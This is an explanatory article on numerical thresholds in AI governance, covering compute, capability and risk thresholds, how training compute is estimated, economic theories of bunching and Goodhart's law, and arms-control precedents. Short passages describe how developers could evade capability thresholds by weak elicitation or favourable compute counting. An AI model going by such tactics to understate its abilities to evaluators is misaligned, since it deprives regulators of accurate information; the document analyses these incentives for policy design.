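# Numerical capability thresholds in AI governance and whether they bring stability

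## What a numerical threshold is and what it could keep stable

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a threshold is a stated value or level at which a duty, restriction or further check begins. Lawmakers, export authorities and AI companies all use thresholds. The best known is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of computer arithmetic, such as an addition. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. Several AI companies instead tie their safeguards to levels of ability. A numerical threshold is appealing because developers can read it in advance and regulators can apply it to everyone in the same way.

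But a threshold can stay fixed while the capabilities it was meant to indicate change. The AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as a sign of "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), that standard rises as the leading models improve, whereas the 10^25 figure changes only if the Commission amends it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that the compute used in training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run three years from now would use 64 times as many operations as today's. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then be more capable than one trained with the same amount three years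 earlier, but much further behind the leading models.

### Compute, capability and risk

AI rules set numerical thresholds on different quantities. A *compute threshold* is set on an input, training compute, which is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. This total is measured in FLOP, while FLOP/s measures speed. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with the A100, an NVIDIA AI chip that runs at up to 312 trillion FLOP/s. At full speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so reaching 10^25 FLOP in that time would take about 53,000 chips. Rules on chips use speed. US export controls, for example, rely on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how fast a chip computes.

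A *capability threshold* is a level of what a model can do. A company or regulator may state it as a test score or in words, such as the ability to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contain such thresholds. A model that reaches one needs stronger controls. Test scores depend on *elicitation*, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Stronger elicitation can raise the same model's score from low to high. Capability can also be measured by a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50%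 succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and size of harm that a regulator or company is willing to tolerate. Other industries have long used them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation standard that failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An AI threshold might require that a model raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given cost by no more than a set number of percentage points.

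More training compute tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but both links are loose. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore treat capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as a very imperfect one. However, training compute is the easiest of the three to measure, and risk is the hardest.

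| Threshold on | When a developer can know the value | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly well in the last days before the main training run | Regulators and cloud companies, from hardware records |
| Capability | After training, and only as well as elicitation allows | Testers with enough access to the model |
| Risk | At no stage yet with much confidence | Experts can review an estimate, but nobody can measure the risk directly |

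*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a timeline for estimating a model's training compute. Three to twelve months before training, while the developer is still planning its infrastructure, the estimate is very uncertain. Trial runs two to six weeks before training starts reduce the uncertainty. The estimate is good once the developer has settled the design and committed the chips, and the training run then takes two to six months. Nobody can test the model's capabilities before the run, because the model does not exist yet. A developer can forecast test scores from smaller models, and the Commission will consider such forecasts when a developer disputes its model's classification, but they are subject to kinds of error that do not affect a purchase order for chips.

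Outside checks on compute are possible because cloud companies, which rent out the chips, already keep records of how many a customer used and for how long. Those records show the rough size of a training run without exposing the model's design. But as Erben and colleagues point out, a developer could split a run among several cloud companies, and the records are less useful as an independent check when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same firm.

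### How to estimate training compute

For most large language models a short formula is enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, whole words or parts of words, from which the model learns. The factor of 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and produces a prediction, which takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training program works back through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as many operations, 4 per parameter, because the program has to compute both a correction for the parameter and an error signal for the layer before it.

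Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just under the EU line of 10^25. The same model would cross the line with about 24 trillion tokens. Now take 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold. The second case has the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues compared the short formula for that model with a detailed count that includes the extra computation needed for long texts. The detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which differs from the short formula's result by about 6%.

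There is more doubt about what to put into the formula. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and only those active parameters count. If the 405-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters per token, the result for the same text would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU line.

People also disagree about which stages of training to count. The AI Act counts all activities that enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another model). Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that privately generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because the research linking compute to performance is based on that run and because fine-tuning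 usually added only about 1% when they wrote. The 70-billion-parameter model above stays at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP on the narrow count, but on the broad count, more than 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning and synthetic data would put it over the 10^25 threshold.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved in practice, typically 20% to 60%. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates so that a regulator can compare them, although the two can differ by a factor of up to two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. The Commission accepts any method as long as the developer believes the result is accurate within 30%. With that margin, a run reported at between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could actually be on either side of the threshold.

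### Absolute and relative thresholds

An *absolute threshold* is a fixed value, such as 10^25 FLOP, that changes only when someone amends it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must amend the EU figure when technological developments call for it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise lawmakers to provide for such changes from the start and to include the option of replacing the metric altogether.

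A *relative threshold* is tied to the largest training run so far and rises with it, without any amendment. Erben and colleagues discuss a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If the largest run grew fourfold over the next year, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26. A developer whose models stayed at 10^26 FLOP would be above the threshold in the first year and below it in the second.

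Capability thresholds can also be relative. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. It pairs this relative definition with an absolute number, and the two diverge unless someone intervenes, sometimes quickly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts compute thresholds into those above, at and below the frontier (the level of the most advanced models), and gives 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP as the current values. If training runs grow fourfold a year, the frontier advances tenfold in about 20 months, and the labels are then out of date.

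### The three jobs of a threshold

A threshold can trigger an evaluation or review of any model above it, with the result deciding what happens next. It can trigger a duty, such as reporting serious incidents or protecting the model against theft. Or it can set a limit that nobody may exceed, as when an arms treaty caps a class of missiles.

Some regimes combine these jobs. Koessler and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, so that figure works as a ceiling. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two values, the operator must reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

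How accurate a proxy must be depends on what the threshold is used for. If crossing the threshold triggers a review, a harmless model that crosses it wastes some of the developer's and regulator's time. If the threshold is a ceiling, the same error bans a harmless model, and the opposite error permits a dangerous one. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute thresholds to serve as an initial filter, followed by capability tests to determine which safeguards a model needs. They accept precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided that developers are allowed to drop any that later prove unnecessary.

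Koessler and colleagues would base decisions about safeguards mainly on capability thresholds, which they would set using risk thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk it will tolerate, then trace the paths by which a capability could lead to harm, and then look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Tracing the paths is the hard step, because a general-purpose model opens more of them than anyone can list.

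The EU threshold works partly as a filter and partly as a trigger for duties. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission may agree and release the developer from the resulting obligations. Those obligations apply while the Commission considers the argument.

### Four meanings of stability

*Stability of the number* means that the stated value stays the same over time. It is the easiest kind of stability to observe, since it only requires comparing two versions of the same rule, but it guarantees the least about whether anything else stays stable.

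*Stability of coverage* means that the kind and number of models or firms above the threshold stay roughly the same. Keeping the kind stable and keeping the number stable can require opposite changes. A regulator that wants to catch every model of a certain ability has to lower a compute threshold as training methods improve. One that wants to catch only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues recommend, has to raise it as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler would also raise a threshold if the models above it proved to pose little risk, or if falling costs brought many small developers into scope. They consider it an open question whether thresholds should rise or fall over time.

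*Predictability for developers* means that a developer can tell in advance whether a rule will cover it and what the rule will require. A constant number helps only if the developer can also forecast which side of it its model will fall on. Developers can usually do this for training compute, but a capability threshold may stay the same for years and still leave a developer unsure whether its model crosses it until the tests are done. A number that changes every year is still predictable if the regulator publishes the schedule and keeps to it.

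*Stability between rivals* means that competing states or firms can see each other keeping to a limit and have little reason to break it first. It matters most for ceilings. A relative threshold would make a poor ceiling because whoever trains the largest model raises the limit for everyone. An absolute ceiling avoids that problem but still needs reliable measurement. A 30% margin of error is tolerable in a notification to a regulator, but it could make rivals who distrust each other suspect cheating even when both are honest.

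Stable coverage and predictability for developers can conflict directly. Suppose a regulator wants its compute threshold to catch the same group of leading models each year. With fourfold annual growth in training compute, the threshold has to double every six months, from 10^25 FLOP today to 2 × 10^25 and then to 4 × 10^25. A developer plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP that will finish in nine months, when the threshold will be 2 × 10^25 and the run will be covered. If the run slips by three months, the threshold will have risen to 4 × 10^25 and the run will no longer be covered. The developer cannot rely on either date, because the regulator can only guess at the growth rate. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds linked to the largest runs "may create planning uncertainty", and add that leading laboratories might disclose information strategically to shift the threshold.

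If the regulator keeps the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, every developer whose training runs exceed it knows today that the rule will cover its models. These include many developers that the regulator never meant to examine. For thresholds that do change, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish projected ranges before each review. The projections would help developers plan, but they would not bind the regulator, and a developer close to the edge of a range would still have to wait for the decision.

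## What theory predicts about fixed numbers

Regulators had to choose between fixed numbers and case-by-case judgement long before AI, in fields from road traffic to labour law. Legal scholars and economists have studied the drawbacks of each approach and how people respond to it. Their work suggests that a fixed number will support some kinds of stability and undermine others.

### Rules and standards

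A legislature can forbid driving above 90 kilometres an hour, or it can require drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards, when judging a particular case.

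A rule usually costs more to write, because lawmakers have to find out in advance where the line should be. A standard usually costs more to use, because everyone affected has to work out what it requires, and a court may have to work it out again. Lawmakers pay for the writing once, while the costs of use return with every case. A rule therefore pays when the same kind of case comes up often:

number of cases needed = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving each time someone applies it

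Suppose a rule for AI models costs €10 million more to develop than a standard, and saves €200,000 in legal advice and expert assessment each time someone applies it. It pays for itself after 50 cases. If changes in the field make the rule useless after two years, all 50 cases have to come up in that time.

Frontier AI does not clearly meet this condition. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. On the invented figures, 165 cases would justify writing the rule about three times, which is too few if each generation of models needs a new rule.

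Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about safety requirements in *From Principles to Rules*. They advise governments to start with high-level principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, closely monitor how developers carry them out, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. Their advice rests on seven stated assumptions. Some restate Kaplow's condition for AI, namely that the risks change quickly, many safety practices are new, and regulators lack the expertise to write detailed rules. Another is that developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, which is easier to accept for a company with a large legal department than for the smaller developers that cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. Schuett and colleagues concede that more rules might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong, and that some requirements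 could be rules from the start.

A compute threshold is a good candidate for such an early rule. The EU's 10^25 figure determines which developers have the extra duties, while the duties themselves, such as assessing and mitigating systemic risk, are closer to standards. Every developer of a large model has to ask whether it is covered, so the question comes up far more than 165 times, and most developers can answer it with one multiplication. A capability threshold has less of this advantage. If every application requires expert testing and an argument about elicitation, it may take as much work to apply as a standard, even though it contains a number.

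### Notches and bunching

A fixed threshold also gives people a reason to stay just below it. Economists use "notch" for a point where a small change brings a sudden jump in cost, and "bunching" for the resulting cluster of people or firms just below it.

Suppose a developer gains €0.5 million, after paying for chips and electricity, from each extra 10^24 FLOP. Crossing a threshold at 10^25 FLOP would add €5 million in compliance costs.

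| Size of training run | Value of the compute above 10^25 FLOP | Cost of crossing | Result compared with stopping at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | €1 million | €5 million | €4 million worse |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | €2.5 million | €5 million | €2.5 million worse |
| 2 × 10^25 | €5 million | €5 million | No difference |
| 3 × 10^25 | €10 million | €5 million | €5 million better |

Every run between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP is worse for this developer than stopping at the threshold. If all developers were in the same position, there would be a cluster of models at 10^25 FLOP, none between there and 2 × 10^25, and the usual spread above that. The width of the gap is the cost of crossing divided by the value of each extra unit of compute. Doubling the compliance cost would move the upper end of the gap to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. For a leading developer that gains €5 million from each extra 10^24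 FLOP, the gap would end at 1.1 × 10^25, and the threshold would hardly affect its plans.

Growth also limits bunching. If a developer's preferred training run grows fourfold a year, it goes from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, so this notch would hold the developer back for at most six months. A chipmaker can sell one design for much longer, and chipmakers have designed products to sit just below US export limits.

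A developer's incentive to stay below a threshold also depends on whether the cost of crossing recurs with each model. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, model a size threshold in French labour law as a one-off cost, which a firm pays the first time it reaches the threshold, plus a continuing payroll tax. An AI developer likewise has to build a testing team and write its procedures only once, but must evaluate each new model. After its first crossing, it has less reason to keep later models below the threshold, so bunching should be more common among developers that have not yet crossed.

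### French firms with 50 employees

The French threshold of 50 employees is one of the best-measured notches. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied it in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using firms' tax data from 1995 to 2007. A firm that reached the threshold had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and bear higher costs for collective dismissals.

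In most countries, the number of firms falls smoothly as firm size rises. In France, the researchers found a bulge just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the gap extended to about 59 employees and that, above it, firms of every size were rarer than the pattern among smaller firms would predict. Firms also tended to stay just below the threshold. About 12% of those with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

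Garicano and colleagues calculated from these distortions that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The equivalent tax depends heavily on how fast a firm's returns diminish as it grows, and ranged from 0.7% to 5.9% across the values they tried. But the 3.4% estimate fell only to about 3.3% when they assumed that returns diminish much faster.

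The jump in cost at the fiftieth employee was only about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage, but even a small jump can cause bunching, because a firm that would ideally have 51 employees loses very little by stopping at 49. The table above omits this effect because it values every extra operation equally. In practice, the last few operations of a training run are probably worth less than the first, which would widen the gap.

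But firms reported their own employee numbers in the tax data. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated firm sizes from payroll records, which are harder for employers to manipulate because errors bring heavy fines. The spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that reported fewer employees than they had rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Under-reporting by one employee jumped among firms that had 50, under-reporting by two among firms that had 51, and so on. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when the *declared* size passed 49, so the duties depended on the size that firms declared.

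Garicano and colleagues had also looked at payroll data and still saw a break at 50, though a fainter one. They argue that their cost estimate depends mainly on the shortage of firms at all sizes above the threshold and only partly on the spike. Both teams find bunching in the declared numbers, but they disagree about how many firms actually stayed small.

AI regulators could face the same uncertainty. If many developers report runs just under 10^25 FLOP, some may have trained smaller models and others may have chosen a favourable method of counting. The European Commission's 30% tolerance leaves room for such a choice. A developer with one estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and another of 1.1 × 10^25 has a strong incentive to report the lower one. Regulators could find out how common this is only by comparing the reports with hardware records.

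### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training compute has been a useful proxy for capability because developers use it to gain capability. Once using it also brings legal duties, developers have a reason to seek capability by other means.

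Developers can make a model more capable without a larger main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after that run can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the low end of that range, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25. The EU counts fine-tuning compute, but this barely narrows the gap between measured compute and capability, because fine-tuning can add a lot of capability with few operations. Developers can also let a finished model compute for longer during inference, the stage when it produces answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing compute thresholds do not cover inference.

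Heim and Koessler nevertheless consider training compute fairly hard to game. With a given design and training method, fewer operations produce a weaker model, which will usually be less dangerous too. So a developer that cuts its training run to stay below the threshold has partly done what the regulator wanted. Heim and Koessler distinguish gaming from the gradual improvement of training methods, which would weaken the link between compute and capability even without regulation. To detect Goodhart's law, a researcher would have to show that the link is weakening faster just below a threshold than elsewhere.

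A developer can game a capability threshold by holding back on elicitation, which lowers the model's score without making the model less capable. This also saves the developer money, whereas gaming a compute threshold usually requires some sacrifice.

### Focal points

The American economist Thomas Schelling offered an explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) for why so many people settle on the same kinds of number, even when the exact value of a threshold is partly arbitrary. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither choice was better in itself, but each person expected the other to think of it. Such a solution is now called a focal point, or Schelling point.

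Schelling saw round numbers as focal points in bargaining. He remarked that a car dealer who calculates a lowest possible price of $2,507.63 is practically asking the buyer to knock off the $7.63. A limit of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP would have the same problem. Anyone who wanted 1.5 × 10^25 could ask why the limit shouldn't be there instead, and the next party could ask for 1.8 × 10^25. A power of ten gives everyone an obvious place to stop, even though nobody has shown that danger begins there.

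This only narrows the choice. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them specify limits on computing, and their ceilings on total training compute are all powers of ten, but range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Negotiators would need something else to choose among them, such as a number already in use. Bommasani and colleagues argue from the history of the internet that early governance decisions can shape policy for a long time. Later thresholds may likewise be set near an early one, even if that first number was a rough choice.

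Powers of ten are also far apart. If the natural alternative to 10^25 FLOP is 10^26, a regulator can either keep a limit that fits badly or relax it tenfold. Training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months. Focal points should therefore help keep the number stable but make it harder to keep coverage stable. A round number helps rivals agree on a limit, but each still needs a way to check that the other is keeping to it.

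### The commitment problem

People also fix numbers in advance to bind themselves. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used the example of a flood plain to show why this is difficult. A government announces that it will not build flood defences there, hoping that nobody will move in. But once there are houses on the plain, the government will want to protect them, so people who foresee this will build despite the announcement.

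Suppose an AI company promises to withhold any model that scores above 80% on a test of hacking skill. Its best model scores 30%, so it gives up no revenue by making the promise. Two years later it has a model that scores 82% and would earn €300 million on release. If rewriting the policy would cost the company €50 million in lost trust, it will rewrite the policy. It would have kept the promise if the model were worth only €40 million. A fixed threshold therefore restrains a company only when releasing the model would earn less than revising the threshold would cost. AI companies have revised their safety policies as their models approached the thresholds in them.

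How hard a threshold is to revise depends mostly on who has to agree. A company can change its own policy if its management or board decides to. A developer that wants a higher EU threshold has to persuade the Commission, and a state bound by a treaty normally needs its partners' consent to amend it, though it may be able to withdraw. Publicity also makes revision harder, especially if the commitment is a number. A company that has promised "adequate safeguards" can quietly lower its standard for what is adequate, but readers will notice if 80% becomes 90% in a published policy. They are less likely to notice if the company keeps the 80% and tests less thoroughly.

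Making a number hard to revise is also risky. A regulator can reinterpret a flexible standard gradually, but if a fixed number stops making sense and nobody can adjust it, pressure grows until governments stop enforcing it or scrap it. This happened to the EU's budget rules. Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, governments were to keep their yearly deficits within 3% of GDP, a round figure with little economic theory behind it. France and Germany exceeded it in the early 2000s. In November 2003 the EU's finance ministers suspended the proceedings against them, and in 2005 governments kept the 3% figure but agreed on wider exceptions.

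A standard might have spared the EU that confrontation. But a standard can weaken under pressure from the people it is meant to restrain, and outsiders may not be able to tell when it has stopped restraining them, whereas everyone could see when ministers set the 3% limit aside. A sensible compromise for an AI threshold is to fix the revision procedure in advance, including the dates, the evidence and the body that decides, and to keep the decision away from anyone about to cross the threshold. The number would be less stable but also less likely to be abandoned.

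### Predictions

The theories lead to several predictions about AI thresholds:

- Lawmakers will use numbers mainly to decide who is covered, and standards for most of what covered developers must do. Developers will then be able to predict their coverage better than their duties.
- Products and training runs will bunch below a threshold where crossing is expensive compared with the value of a little more computing power. Bunching should be stronger for chips than for training runs, and some of it may exist only in the reports.
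- A fixed compute threshold will become a worse guide to capability over time, as developers gain more from methods that it does not count. Where capability thresholds carry costly duties, developers will have an incentive to test weakly.
- Regulators will leave round numbers alone for long periods and then change them in large steps. Frequent small adjustments would count against the focal-point argument.
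- Organisations that can revise their own thresholds will tend to do so when a model comes close. Thresholds that need the consent of others will last longer, but are more likely to end in non-enforcement or repeal if no one has agreed on a way to update them.

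## Arms limits that count forces, and the AI limits modelled on them

Rival states have set numerical limits on each other's weapons for more than a century, and several groups have modelled draft AI agreements on the resulting treaties. The drafts cap training compute, much as the treaties capped warships, missiles or explosions. How well the treaty limits worked depended largely on what the parties counted and how they could check it.

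### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleship fleets that would strain their budgets. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that limited each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which set a 5:5:3 ratio between the three largest navies. A new capital ship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and the parties agreed to build none for ten years, with a few exceptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the treaty as a precedent for limits set below what states already have, since the naval powers had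 to scrap dozens of capital ships to comply.

A ship's displacement, which equals its weight, changes with what is on board, so the treaty's tonnage limits needed a rule for what to count. The treaty used "standard displacement", the weight of a fully manned and armed ship with its ammunition and stores but without fuel. Navies that had to cross oceans could therefore carry more fuel without giving up guns or armour.

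The parties exchanged lists of their capital ships and had to announce the size of each replacement, but the treaty provided for no inspections. Foreign observers could still count the ships, since a battleship took about three years to build in a yard that was hard to hide, but they had no way to weigh them. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers displaced more than 11,000 tons against a limit of 10,000. British officers saw one up close when it came to Gibraltar for repairs in 1936 and concluded that it was well over the limit. Italy's *Littorio*-class battleships, officially 35,000 tons, displaced more than 40,000.

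The ships the treaty left out weakened it more than hidden tonnage did. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but a navy could build as many cruisers as it liked. Few existing cruisers came close to these limits, but all five navies began building ones that did, so the upper limit became a standard design. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruiser totals. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set them for the three largest navies, with one total for cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches and another for those with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan then built the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns per ship, and later replaced them with 8-inch guns.

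The treaty kept the balance of capital ships between rivals stable for about twelve years. The navies could plan well ahead because the treaty listed which ships each could replace and in which year. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed two years later. Britain, France and the United States kept the 35,000-ton limit in a new treaty but raised it to 45,000 tons in 1938, under a clause that let them respond to rivals outside the agreement. By then battleship tonnage had become a poorer measure of naval strength. The 1922 treaty had capped the tonnage of aircraft carriers, but not the number or quality of the aircraft that made them dangerous.

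### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles (long-range missiles based on land or in submarines, and heavy bombers). The treaty took effect in February 2011, and both sides had seven years to meet the limits.

Each side could watch the other's missile fields and submarine ports by satellite. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year, gave every missile and bomber an identification number, and notified each other when they moved one. Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count the covered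 warheads.

A few spot checks can deter a lot of cheating. Suppose a country understates the warheads on one missile in ten. Ten random checks a year would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one false declaration in the first year, and about an 88% chance over two years. A country that wanted an important advantage would have to cheat on many missiles, which would make discovery more likely.

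The treaty used a different rule for bombers, counting each one as a single warhead. An American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, but neither country keeps its bombers loaded in peacetime, so inspectors counting the weapons on board would usually have found none. Counting the stored weapons would have meant searching the bunkers. Under the treaty's rule, a country with 60 bombers, each able to carry 16 weapons, would add 60 rather than 960 to its official total. If it also had 1,490 warheads on its missiles, it would be exactly at the limit of 1,550 but able to deliver 2,450. Both governments knew about this gap and accepted it because they could apply the rule without argument. An inaccurate count can still support stability between rivals if both know about the inaccuracy and neither can exploit it secretly.

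Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In the last full exchange of data, for September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads and the United States 1,420. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits. The United States then withheld its own data. The treaty allowed only one extension, already used, and expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump called instead for a new and better treaty. Russia's foreign minister said a few days later that Russia would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did.

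The treaty's limits stayed the same for 15 years, but inspectors could check them for only the first nine. After that, each government had to rely on its satellites and other intelligence. It could still count silos and submarines this way, but with less certainty about warheads. The treaty also didn't cover Russia's large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons or any of China's growing arsenal.

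### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 not to test nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The limit applied from March 1976. By then both countries tested only underground, so each had to infer the other's yields from how much the ground shook.

Seismologists measured the magnitude of the waves that reached distant stations and converted it into a yield with a formula of this kind:

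magnitude = a + b × log10(yield in kilotons)

The values of a and b depend on the rock. Hot rock deep under the American test site in Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the older, colder rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. Published estimates are about a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for hard rock in Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the Soviet site. With these values, a 150-kiloton explosion would have a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet test would estimate its yield at about 460 kilotons, three times the limit, and report a violation.

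American analysts knew that the sites differed, but they disagreed about how large the correction should be. They needed data from Soviet tests of known yield to settle the disagreement. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification, which the US Senate did not approve until 1990, partly because of doubts about verification.

Even with the right correction, the US government put the uncertainty in yield estimates at a factor of two, so a test estimated at 150 kilotons was probably between 75 and 300. If the errors have no bias, half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will produce estimates above the limit. If errors of this size are also normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, about one in five of those tests will produce an estimate above 200. The two governments had already agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count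 as violations, because designers cannot predict a yield exactly.

In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations, and the Soviet Union made similar accusations about American tests. Many seismologists thought the administration's correction for the Soviet site was too small. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Analysts could judge the pattern over many tests much better than any single test, but governments accuse each other over particular tests.

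The two countries eventually solved the problem by measuring closer to the explosion. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site. The Americans used a cable in a hole near the nuclear device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists could estimate the yield to within about 30% from how fast the cable shortened. Under a protocol signed in 1990, each side had the right to make such measurements on site, or to use seismic stations inside the other country, for tests planned above 50 kilotons. For tests above 35 kilotons, inspectors could also examine the rock.

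The treaty entered into force with this protocol in December 1990, two months after the last Soviet test. The United States stopped testing in 1992. The 150-kiloton limit therefore never changed while it mattered, and both countries seem to have kept to it, but for most of that time it gave them little reassurance. A treaty that limited AI systems by their test scores would also depend on an inference, from a model's answers to its abilities.

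### NATO's spending targets

NATO members use a number as a floor for defence spending. In 2014 they agreed that those spending less than 2% of GDP would move towards that level within ten years. Only three members met it at the time. By 2025 NATO expected all members with armed forces to meet it, and that June they agreed on a new target of 5% by 2035. At least 3.5% is to be core defence spending, and up to 1.5% can go to related purposes such as infrastructure, civil preparedness and industry.

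Allies can verify defence spending from published budgets, but it measures resources, and two countries can spend the same share of GDP and get very different forces. The share can also rise while the forces stay the same. If a country spends €4 billion on defence and a recession cuts its GDP from €200 billion to €180 billion, the share rises from 2% to 2.2%. Greece was one of the three NATO members above 2% in 2014, after its economy had shrunk by about a quarter over several years.

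Whether a country meets a spending target also depends on what counts as defence spending. NATO's definition includes military pensions, which do not add to a country's fighting power. In 2015 Britain stayed above 2% partly by reporting items it had previously left out, such as war pensions and contributions to UN peacekeeping, which NATO's rules allowed. The new 1.5% category gives countries more choice over what to count, and Italian ministers suggested in 2025 that a planned bridge to Sicily might qualify.

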